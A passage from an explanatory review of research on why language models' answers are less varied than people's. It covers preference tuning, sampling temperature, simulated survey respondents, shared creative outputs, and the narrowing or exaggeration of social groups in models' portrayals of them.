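Tuning could narrow a model's answers even if the raters had no opinion on the question. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, as psychologists have found in other settings. To test this, they formed 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They then checked whether people rated an answer as more helpful when a model without alignment tuning was more likely to write it.

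People did. *Verbalized Sampling* describes the reward as

r(y) = true quality of y + α × ln(old probability of y),

plus a noise term. A positive α means that raters favour typical text. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which of two models supplied the probabilities, with a margin of 0.07 in each case. Putting this reward into the tuning formula raises every old probability to the power 1 + α/β. If all three answers in the opening example are equally good and α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rescaling gives about 78/20/2. The majority answer gains 18 percentage points only because it was more common to begin with.

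The evidence for the direction of this bias is stronger than the evidence for its size. Familiar text may also be clearer, so some of the preference could reflect real quality that a correctness rating misses. Zhang and colleagues estimated α as 0.57 from the average predictability of each word, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimate can't be used in it directly. Replacing the human raters with models would probably not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research suggesting that models give higher ratings to text that is easy for them to predict, no matter who wrote it.

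### Concepts before and after tuning

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether learning from preferences makes simulated people more alike. They compared five pairs of models, all of the same size. In each pair, one model had learned from human or AI preferences and the other had not.

Their first test was to pick the colour that goes with a word. If one person picks blue for "obligation" and another picks grey, the two may have different associations, or both may be guessing. Asking everyone twice helps distinguish these cases. If people are all guessing in the same way, one person's two answers will differ as much as the answers of two different people. If people have different associations, each person's two answers will be more alike than the answers of different people.

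In an earlier study, people had twice chosen colours for 199 words. Murthy and colleagues compared how much these choices varied between people with how much they varied within one person, and found an average gap of 15.82. They then had each model answer as 150 simulated participants. Two models gave too many unusable answers, and none of the others reached the human figure. Preference-tuned models scored 0.495 lower on average than the rest, although the pair based on Google's Gemma went against this pattern at some temperatures.

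The second test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the answers to estimate the probability that a population has more than one concept of the same word. Among people, the average probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Preference tuning lowered the probability for language models by 0.079, and only a few models without such tuning reached the human level. Unlike people, the language models generally did not show more variety in their concepts of politicians than of animals.

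These results support the claim that preference tuning reduces variety, but the reduction looks modest. If the 0.495 is in the same units as the 15.82, preference tuning accounts for only a small part of the gap between models and people. However, nearly all the "untuned" models had already been trained on example answers, the step in which Olmo 3's Think version lost most of its diversity. The only exception, Llama, gave too many unusable answers to include. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the effect of training on example answers, which may be the more damaging part of alignment tuning. All ten models were also small by current standards.

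### Drawing the answer

A trained model assigns a score z to every possible next word, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature, τ, enters at this point:

probability of word i = exp(zᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(zⱼ ÷ τ) over all words j.

This is the same as raising the model's original probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them before rescaling, so 60/30/10 becomes about 78/20/2, as in the example of typical text. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely word.

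As Xie and Xie (2025) note in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, developers usually set the temperature between 0 and 1 to make answers more reliable. Many also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely words that together reach a set share of the probability. If that share is 90%, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for three answers become 67%, 33% and 0%, so the third answer never appears, however many times a researcher repeats the question.

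The effects of tuning and sampling multiply. The table shows both effects on the opening example, assuming each answer is a single word.

| | Majority answer | Second answer | Third answer | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, or a perfect text predictor | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| Temperature of 0.5 only | 78% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| Tuning only (reward 1 for the majority, β = 0.5) | 92% | 6% | 2% | 85% |
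| Tuning, then a temperature of 0.5 | 99.5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 99% |

Sampling can't fully explain why a model's answers narrow. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 gave a single survey option a probability above 0.99, and they measured that probability before sampling. Karouzos and colleagues used the same sampling settings for every version of Olmo 3, so the differences between versions must come from training.

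Raising the temperature cannot simply undo this narrowing either. The temperature would have to be about 3.9 to make the tuned model's majority answer once again only twice as likely as the second. That would change the three answers' shares from 92%, 6% and 2% to 53%, 27% and 20%, giving the smallest group double its true share. Temperature also applies to every word, including those that hold a sentence together, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 already produced nonsense at 1.4.

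Because temperature acts on words, it can also favour a less common opinion. Suppose people express the majority view in 20 equally common ways, each beginning with a different word, while each of the other views has only one wording. The majority's 60% is then spread over 20 openings of 3% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the majority view falls to about 15% and the second view rises to 76%. This can happen when models answer in their own words, but not in a multiple-choice survey where each option has one label.

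### Average, most common or most typical

Xie and Xie describe the overall result as regression toward the mean. In one demonstration, they asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans. When they supplied only age, race and gender, the predicted incomes varied far less than the real ones. Adding occupations and past incomes restored some of the variation. In the other demonstration, ChatGPT wrote abstracts for 2,000 scientific papers. These were nearly as diverse as the originals only when ChatGPT had the full original abstract to revise.

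The income result depends partly on the request, because asking for a prediction invites an average in a way that asking for a plausible individual does not. A human forecaster who knew only someone's age, race and gender would also give similar figures for similar people, without believing that they all earn the same. But the abstracts were also too alike, even though they were not forecasts.

One of Xie and Xie's two explanations is that human variety is infinite while a model has a finite number of parameters, the numbers it adjusts in training. But a bell curve has only two parameters and can be any width, and a model with limited information about people can still produce varied answers by drawing them at random. Those answers lose their connection to particular people. Xie and Xie make this point themselves when they write that leftover variation in a model is random, while a real person's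 religious or political views are lasting and meaningful.

Their other explanation is that models aim at average accuracy. They acknowledge that training makes a model approximate the proportions in its data, so this explanation rests mainly on low temperatures and similar sampling rules. Those rules favour the most common answer rather than the mean. In the earlier example of a five-point scale, 60% of people choose 1 and 40% choose 5, giving a mean of 2.6. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that had learned these proportions would choose 1 about 69% of the time, and its mean would fall to 2.2, further from the human mean and closer to the largest group's answer. The most common answer is close to the mean only when most people are already near the middle, as in a bell curve.

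"Most common" therefore better describes what low temperatures do to a set of fixed answers. After preference tuning, though, the most likely answer may be one that raters liked but few people hold. "Most typical" fits if it means conventional, as it does in *Verbalized Sampling*, but the term has nearly the opposite meaning in information theory. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) defines a typical sample as one about as likely as the average sample, and notes that the single most likely outcome is usually not typical. For example, if 100 random people answered the opening question, about 40 would normally give one of the two minority answers. The most likely sequence of 100 answers is the majority answer every time, but the chance of getting it from real people is 0.6¹⁰⁰, less than one in a billion trillion.

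## How far model answers vary less than human answers

To find out how narrow a model's answers are, researchers give models and people the same questions and compare the spread of their answers. The result depends on how they measure spread and whose answers they compare.

### Measuring spread

For answers on a numerical scale, the usual measure is the ratio of the variances, or of the standard deviations, of the model and human answers. A variance 100 times smaller means a standard deviation only 10 times smaller, so the same gap looks larger as a ratio of variances. Both measures give a lot of weight to distant answers, so one stray answer can make a uniform set look varied. The median absolute deviation, the median distance of the answers from their median, avoids this problem but can miss real minorities, because it is zero whenever more than half of the answers are identical.

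For choices and free text, researchers can count distinct answers. A raw count grows with the size of the sample and treats an answer that one person gave like an answer that 500 people gave. The effective number of answers corrects for this:

effective number = exp(−sum of p ln p),

where p is each answer's share. Answers split 60/30/10 count as about 2.5 equally common answers, and answers split 90/5/5 as about 1.5. Someone still has to decide which answers are the same, for example whether "time is a thief" and "time is a pickpocket" are one idea or two.

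A third method uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated, and the distance is 1 minus the similarity. This method doesn't require sorting answers into categories, but the distance also reflects topic, length and phrasing. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of model answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to different prompts. Two answers can therefore have a high similarity mainly because they answer the same question.

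### One model asked a thousand times

Abdurahman and colleagues took a moral questionnaire that 3,902 people from 19 populations had already answered and had GPT-3.5 answer it 1,000 times. The questionnaire measures how much people value care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Even with settings meant to maximize variation, the variance of the model's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than that of the people's answers, depending on the value. In standard deviations, the people's answers were about 7 to 11 times as spread out.

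Combining 19 populations adds differences between countries to the human variance, but this cannot explain the gap between human and model answers. Even if country accounted for 31% of the human variance, as it did for views of sexuality in the World Values Survey, removing it would only reduce that variance from 43 to about 30. GPT-3.5's answers also varied less than human answers on questionnaires about authoritarianism, thinking styles and personality. On personality, they varied less than those of liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately.

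GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the comparison would be flawed even with a newer model. As Abdurahman and colleagues acknowledge, giving a model the same prompt repeatedly is like questioning one participant over and over. A person who filled in a moral questionnaire 1,000 times would also give much the same answers, but this would not show that people agree about morality. Variation across repeated runs of one prompt is comparable only to variation within one person, such as the difference between someone's two colour choices in the study by Murthy and colleagues. The human variation that Abdurahman and colleagues measured also includes differences between people.

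The objection matters less for studying what users receive, because a thousand people who ask the same model the same question get the narrow set of answers that the experiment measured. But to judge whether a model can stand in for a sample of people, a researcher should describe a different person in each prompt, basing the descriptions on the people who answered the survey. The model and the participants should get the same question wording and answer scale. The researcher should also run each description several times, because people who share an age, income and party still disagree. Ideally, the human participants would also answer twice.

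### A different persona for each answer

In 2023, political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas based on 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Study, a survey of political attitudes. Each persona specified traits such as age, race, income, party and ideology. Answering as each persona 30 times, the model rated feelings towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

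Every average was within one standard deviation of the human average, which is a lenient test when people disagree widely, and the order of the groups was roughly right. But the ratings were too close together, especially for racial and religious groups. The gap between partisans' feelings towards their own party and the other had a standard deviation of 31.4 points among real people and 16.1 among simulated ones, so the simulated variance was about four times smaller. This is much closer to the human variance than the 43-fold difference, but the questions were different and these personas stated the party and ideology that the ratings largely depend on. The same prompt also produced a different distribution of answers in July 2023 than in April, so any such ratio describes only one version of a model.

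The shortfall was smaller in *AI as Respondent* (2026), where models rated written descriptions of families, again with personas based on real respondents. The variance of the models' ratings was 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. However, the variance in such a survey normally includes differences between the families. Both people and models gave higher ratings to families with good communication and higher incomes, so a model whose simulated respondents all agreed would still have some variance. A low overall variance also may not show which variation is missing. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models on private consumer data that they were unlikely to have seen in training. The models reproduced average preferences reasonably well but not the variability in the quantities people bought, including unusually large or small purchases.

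Economists have found the same problem in models' inflation expectations. In *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*, Dalloul and Pfeifer compared five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, with two surveys of American households and one of professional forecasters. According to *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026), the models came within a percentage point of the average expectation but gave far too narrow a range of answers. These models, from 2024 and early 2025, are newer than ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo but no longer current.

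An accurate average may not show that a model has simulated anyone. *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) compared simulated respondents with one of the same household surveys. It found that the simulated answers were too uniform and responded too weakly to trends, and that there were signs the survey's results might have been in the training data. A model trained on the published average can repeat it for every persona. Towards Data Science's *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* reports that making models "unlearn" information restored some of the variation, which fits this explanation.

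Even if model answers varied as much as human answers, they could vary in a different way. Joachim Jose Rillo of Yale University divided the variation in inflation expectations into lasting differences between individuals and changes over time. Among real households, most of the variation came from lasting differences, as some households keep expecting higher inflation than others. Among simulated respondents, most of it came from changes over time, which means that their expectations tended to rise and fall together. Rillo compares this to an economic model with a single "representative" household.

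### Narrow answers in the wrong place

Models' narrow answers were close to the human average in the inflation surveys, but this is not true on every topic, so researchers cannot rely on them to estimate that average. Using opinion polls, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Bias* that models' answers varied little on each topic and were strongly biased, in a direction that changed randomly from one topic to the next. An earlier version of the paper describes the answers to each question as covering only a small region of "social space", and a different region every time.

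This finding contradicts both the common view that models represent the public well and the common view that they consistently favour the opinions of particular social groups. A consistent bias would be easier to correct. If a model were always 10 points too liberal, a researcher could subtract 10, but no single correction works for a model that is 10 points too liberal on one topic and 10 points too conservative on the next. These errors also cancel out when the researcher averages across topics, so the model looks more accurate than it is.

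Somewhat newer models also give answers that cluster narrowly around a different value from people's answers, though not on every question. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models, most of them released in 2025, what would be legally reasonable in 25 situations. Each model answered every question 20 times without a persona. About 250 people answered the same questions, and another 250 said what would be ideal instead. The table compares some of the judgments of what is reasonable, with spread measured by the median absolute deviation.

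| | People's median | Models' median | People's spread | Models' spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 25 | 10 |
| Length of a police traffic stop, in minutes | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Wait for a criminal trial, in weeks | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal, in days | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |

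On the first two questions, the models' answers vary less than people's and are far from the human median. The detention question shows that models' answers don't always vary less. Patel and colleagues list this measure for 22 questions, and the models varied less than people on 13, equally on four and more on five. Because the answers of all 26 models are combined, a wide spread may mean that the models differ from each other, even if each one gives the same answer each time.

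A separate statistical test found a difference in spread on 20 of the 25 questions. One of the 20 was about the reasonable number of data breaches per year at a technology company. On that question, the median absolute deviation was zero for both people and models because most of each group gave the same answer, but the test also took the remaining answers into account. Patel and colleagues had removed extreme answers before making these comparisons, which probably makes people look more alike than they are.

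### Whether using several models helps

If each model has its own narrow range, a researcher or writer could get some variety back by using several models. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this by giving three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Respondents listed unusual uses for common objects, such as a fork; wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before; and named ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. For the main comparison, they kept only seven models, each from a different developer, and calculated the average embedding distance between different respondents' answers.

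| | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chains | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, scoring slightly higher on two tests and lower on the word chains. Their lack of variety appears only when the answers are compared with each other. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, cite research on the unrelated-words test in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists.

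Some of the similarity came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which halved the gap. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and promising $200 for the best score, raised their distance on the full answers from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. Using models from different developers made little difference. In a further test with ten objects, their average distance was 0.445, compared with 0.441 between five versions of Meta's Llama.

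Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. They report detailed results for 25 of the models, each of which answered every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

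*Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers for comparison. It used pairs of answers chosen at random from the whole collection, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, and a revised version of the paper acknowledges that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas had similarities at about the low end of the study's 0.71 to 0.82 range. They do not think this accounts for all of the similarity the study found. Under a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of the study's pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas.

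Schaeffer and colleagues also reread 2,150 of the original answers to a request for a metaphor involving time and found a river in 90% of them. Jiang and colleagues had described a second cluster of answers about weaving, but that image appeared in only 3%. This is limited evidence that models vary less than people, because the river metaphor is ancient and nobody has measured how often people would choose it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett's study is smaller but has better evidence that its human answers came from people. They removed 12 suspected bots and checked their human results against tests that people had taken in person before chatbots became common.

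Newer models seem to answer at least as much alike as older ones did. Patel, Crossman and colleagues compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the object test, the average distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest to below 0.40 among the latest. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each prompt once. The researchers did not control for length or structure, so some of the trend could come from models adopting a similar format, which Wenger and Kenett found can affect these distances.

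Models seem to leave out some good ideas as well as bad ones. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared unusual uses for a brick from 240 people and 66 models. They scored how far each set of answers fell outside the common clusters of ideas, and people scored about 1.5 standardized units higher on average than models. Human raters judged the people's answers that were furthest from the models' to be slightly more original than the other human answers (a standardized slope of 0.17).

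In thousands of college admissions essays, those least similar to GPT-5-mini's came from applicants who had slightly higher test scores and later earned slightly higher grades. When people suggested solutions to an interpersonal problem, how much their solutions differed from GPT-5-mini's had almost no relation to how good raters thought they were. The ideas the model tended to miss were about as good as the ones it produced.

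## How models portray social groups and identities

A researcher who asks a model to answer as a blind person, a Black woman or a Republican needs the answers to vary realistically, both within each group and between groups. Models usually make the members of a group too alike. They exaggerate some differences between groups and erase others, depending on the instruction, the trait and the question.

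### Members of a group who sound alike

In the summer of 2023, Wang and colleagues told four models to speak from the perspective of Americans with 16 different identities, such as a Black woman, a Baby Boomer or a person with impaired vision. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. The researchers also recruited 3,200 people. Some answered as members of a group, while others imitated a group they did not belong to.

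Everyone answered in their own words. One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Others asked about political topics on which the groups differ, or whether a message was toxic. Wang and colleagues compared 100 answers from each source for each group. They measured how much the wording and meaning varied, and how many points on a five-point scale the answers covered.

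All four models gave less varied answers than people on every question and by nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points on the rating scale. People rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models', so the ratings aren't fully comparable, but the embeddings lead to the same conclusion. Wizard Vicuna's answers were also too alike, even though its developers had removed moralizing answers from the examples they tuned it on, so efforts to make models inoffensive can't be the only cause.

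The human answers were often informative because of the variety that the models' answers lacked. When the models answered as non-binary people, they tended to describe the same difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. One real participant used both he/him and they/them, and another described misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary.

Wang and colleagues tried to restore the variety by raising GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4. At 1.4, its answers contained as many unusual words and phrases as people's, but only because they had become incoherent. They still varied less in meaning than people's and covered fewer points on the scale.

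Multiple-choice questions can produce even more uniform answers. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on two questions from the 2020 American National Election Study, one about abortion and one about unauthorized immigrants. "Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection. The researchers divided the survey's roughly 6,500 respondents into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, and obtained the probability that each model assigned to every option for each subgroup.

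On abortion, GPT-4 gave a single option more than 95% of the probability in 80% of the subgroups. Among survey respondents, only 40% of subgroups agreed that strongly, and that figure is probably too high because the average subgroup had 16 respondents and a subgroup with one respondent always counts as unanimous. On immigration, GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models gave nearly unanimous answers in almost every subgroup, while survey respondents were nearly unanimous in 30% of subgroups. The smallest Llama model gave more varied answers than the two larger ones.

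Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to give the most common answer because it is the best guess about a person whose views are unknown. Their proof assumes that a model scores a point for each correct guess, which is not how cross-entropy loss works. The proof therefore describes the models' behavior better than it explains how training produced it.

### Groups that models portray as more uniform than others

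People tend to see socially subordinate groups as more alike than dominant ones. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) tests whether GPT-3.5 does something similar. The researchers had it write 52,000 short texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women, in 13 forms including biographies, social media profiles and horror stories. They gave each prompt 500 times and measured how similar every pair of resulting texts was.

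Texts about White Americans varied the most. Compared with them, texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar to each other, those about Asian Americans 0.31, and those about Hispanic Americans 0.18. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more similar to each other than texts about men, and there was no gender difference among White Americans. The main results held with six other ways of computing similarity.

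The racial difference is consistent but modest. If the similarities follow bell curves, a random pair of texts about African Americans has roughly a 60% chance of being more alike than a random pair about White Americans. Part of the difference may come from a shared theme. The two most similar stories about African American men both open in a world "divided by prejudice" and praise a hero who overcomes stereotypes. Lee and colleagues did not compare the texts with human writing, so their experiment does not show whether GPT-3.5 treats the groups more unequally than human authors do.

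### Answers that resemble an outsider's imitation

A model can also portray a group as outsiders do, because outsiders write much of the text that mentions the group. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the four models' answers were closer to what members of a group wrote about themselves or to outsiders' imitations of them. They used six measures of similarity for each model, which gave 24 comparisons for the question about life in American society.

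The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, which gave 48 comparisons for each identity, the answers were closer to the imitations in 32 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model began by explaining that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances" of the Mexican border, which few blind people would think relevant to their views on immigration.

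Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans seldom mention being white, because they see it as the norm, while outsiders may have reason to mention it. Outsiders also often discuss non-binary and blind people.

All six measures use the same answers, so the counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Outsiders' imitations may also be more generic than members' own accounts. If so, a model that gives generic answers would resemble the imitations even if it had learned nothing specifically from outsiders.

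Wang and colleagues got somewhat better results when they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. They tried names because online text is more likely to come with its author's name than with a statement of the author's race. The change usually brought the models' answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote, but not Llama 2's answers for Black men. It helped less for White men and women. A name can't indicate that someone is blind or non-binary, so this method can't help with the two groups that the models misportrayed on both kinds of question.

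### Exaggerated differences between groups

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that models often exaggerate the differences between groups, although critics of simulated respondents had feared that models would erase them. They gave four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the profiles of real people who had answered the American General Social Survey or the World Values Survey. The American profiles listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The models had to predict how each person would answer, "based only on this profile".

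Chen and colleagues then compared how much of the variation in real and simulated answers was between groups. Political views account for about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the real share is about 1.5%, while the simulated share reached about 67%. The proportion of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, but a researcher who relied on the model would conclude that confidence in banks divides left from right.

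Over-determination was also common in the World Values Survey questions, which people in 63 countries answered. Three of the four models significantly inflated the between-group share in at least 30 of 32 combinations of question and group when they gave single answers. But the typical error was much smaller than the one for banks. Across models and surveys, the median excess for single answers ranged from 3 to 14 percentage points.

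Chance could account for much of that. There were only about 100 simulated people per question. If 100 people fall into seven groups and their answers have nothing to do with the groups, the expected between-group share is still

(number of groups − 1) ÷ (number of people − 1) = 6 ÷ 99,

or about 6%, because small groups have slightly different averages by accident. The figure is higher when there are more groups, as there are with countries. Chen and colleagues estimated the human shares from thousands of respondents, which makes this inflation negligible for people. It can't explain a simulated share of 67%.

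The instruction to predict probably explains some of the rest. Suppose political views account for 1.5% of the variation on a question and all seven traits in the profile together account for 5%. An ideal forecaster would give everyone with the same profile the average answer for people like them. The other 95% of the variation would disappear, and political views would account for 1.5 ÷ 5, or 30%, of what remained. Politics would then seem 20 times as decisive as it is, even though the forecaster had every group's average exactly right.

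For the figure to reach 67% in this way, the whole profile could explain only about 2.2% of the real variation, so the other six traits would add almost nothing. More likely, the models also relied on a stereotype about who trusts banks. The over-determination remained when Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of every option, which lets a model represent disagreement among people with the same profile.

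The models' strong assumptions about groups did not help them predict individuals better. Chen and colleagues built a simple lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar traits. It was right 58.9% of the time on the American questions, and no model beat it. On the World Values Survey questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and models giving a single answer were right 17.0% to 24.9% of the time.

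Companies use simulated respondents to decide which part of the public to aim a product or message at, so Chen and colleagues calculated the gap between the highest and lowest groups on each question. The gap between simulated groups was typically two to four times the real one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers put the wrong group highest in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the World Values Survey cases. The most extreme example was a question about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. Real groups with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on this question, while the simulated groups differed by 74.

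Small samples also inflate these gaps. If seven groups of 14 people all answer by tossing a coin, the highest and lowest groups will still differ by about 36 points on average. Some of the smaller false gaps may therefore be noise. The 74-point gap is too large to dismiss as noise, since its margin of error ran from 60 to 86 points.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. When the models gave probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median excess of about 10 percentage points on each survey, compared with about 6 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When they gave single answers on the World Values Survey, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had an excess of 14 points, compared with 3 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

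### Similar answers for groups that disagree

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They defined groups by up to four traits and used human answers about political issues, trolley-style moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites to choose pairs of groups that disagreed strongly. They then had models answer as each group. If the models represented the groups well, the pairs that disagreed most in reality would also disagree most in the simulation.

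The correlations between real and simulated disagreement ranged from −0.37 to 0.30. The lowest was GPT-4o's result for websites, where the pairs with larger real disagreements tended to have smaller simulated ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that models often simulate very similar answers for groups that disagree.

A low correlation can't establish this, because it ignores the size of the gaps. If three pairs of groups are really 30, 35 and 40 points apart, and a model places them 90, 80 and 70 points apart, every simulated gap is far too large, yet the correlation is −1. Choosing only pairs with strong disagreements also narrows the range of real gaps, which tends to weaken any correlation. The study does establish that models misjudge which groups are furthest apart. This finding is compatible with exaggeration, and it agrees with Ratto's comparison of models with North American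 surveys and with the wrongly chosen groups in the study by Chen and colleagues.

### How the task and the trait change the result

Understating the variation within groups can partly explain why models exaggerate the differences between them. In the earlier example of groups averaging 45 and 55, group membership accounts for 6% of the variation among people. If a model gets both averages right but shrinks the standard deviation within each group from 20 to 5, that share rises to 50%. The uniform answers that Wang and colleagues found would therefore inflate the measure that Chen and colleagues used, even if the models got the average differences between groups right.

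The instruction also affects how models portray groups. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people and two models inkblots and abstract art, which have no agreed meaning. In one task, people named the objects, concepts and feeling that an image brought to mind, and the models did the same after an instruction such as "You are a Republican". In the other task, people and models predicted what members of two opposing groups would name.

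The researchers then had GPT-4o mini guess which of the two groups each list of words belonged to. The table shows how often it was right. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | People's own associations | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini as a group member | GPT-4o mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49% | 65% | 51% | 90% |
| Men and women | 54% | 75% | 51% | 85% |
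| Extroverts and introverts | 60% | 77% | 77% | 99.9% |
| City and country people | 51% | 75% | 56% | 95% |
| Morning and night people | 52% | 78% | 65% | 97% |

People from different groups saw much the same range of things in the images, though they expected the groups to differ. GPT-4o mini mostly gave similar associations for both groups when it answered as a member, but sharply different ones when it predicted what each group's members would name. Its predictions also had little in common with what it had named as a group member, or with what real members named. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination" because there was no real difference for the model to exaggerate.

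Two features of the experiment probably enlarged the effect. The prediction task began with a false statement that research had found significant differences between the groups, although people read the same statement and it influenced them less. A model may also recognize its own stereotypes more easily than people's. When Llama did the guessing, it was right less often about GPT-4o mini's predictions (71% to 99.6%), but still more often than about people's (57% to 79%).

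Chen and colleagues asked models for predictions, while Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked them to answer as group members. Their results differ as we would expect from the experiment with images, although the two studies also used different models and questions.

Models usually understate the variation within a group, but they can exaggerate it when asked for a whole distribution of answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, had eight models distribute 1,000 imaginary members of a group among the answers to questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys. These simulated groups were more divided than the real ones. When some of the models instead answered as one person at a time, their answers were more concentrated. Models seem to hedge by putting some people in every category when they have to fill in a whole distribution,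 but keep choosing the same answer when they can give only one.

The same study suggests that models exaggerate some traits more than others. To measure how far each group's answers were from the whole population's, Rennard and Xypolopoulos calculated the percentage of the group who would have to change their answers for the two to match. The table gives the averages for GPT-4o-mini.

| | Real distance | Simulated distance |
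|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Political party | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| Race | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Religion | 8.8% | 9.3% |

GPT-4o-mini nearly doubled the influence of gender and party but not that of race or religion, which had the most influence on people's real answers. Some of the apparent exaggeration may be random, because two runs of the same prompt differed by about 12% on average in the survey where the researchers checked. An accurate average can also hide large errors. On one question about worries over jobs, Hispanic respondents' real answers differed from the average American's by 23%, but GPT-4o-mini predicted no difference. On another, about paying bills, it shifted the answers of people earning over $100,000 in the right direction but 2.5 times too far.

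A model that tends to give each group's most common answer could make both errors. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement. A model that always gives the majority answer would show everyone in the first group agreeing and nobody in the second, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the real figures were 80% and 60%, it would show everyone in both groups agreeing, and the 20-point gap would disappear. Because it would exaggerate the smaller difference and erase the larger one, the model would also score poorly on the test that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used.

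The immigration question in the study by Li and colleagues looks like a case of erasure. About 55% of respondents wanted to let unauthorized immigrants qualify for citizenship if they met certain requirements. All four models' answers matched the respondents' about 55% of the time, the score a model would get by giving that answer for every respondent.

### People with several identities

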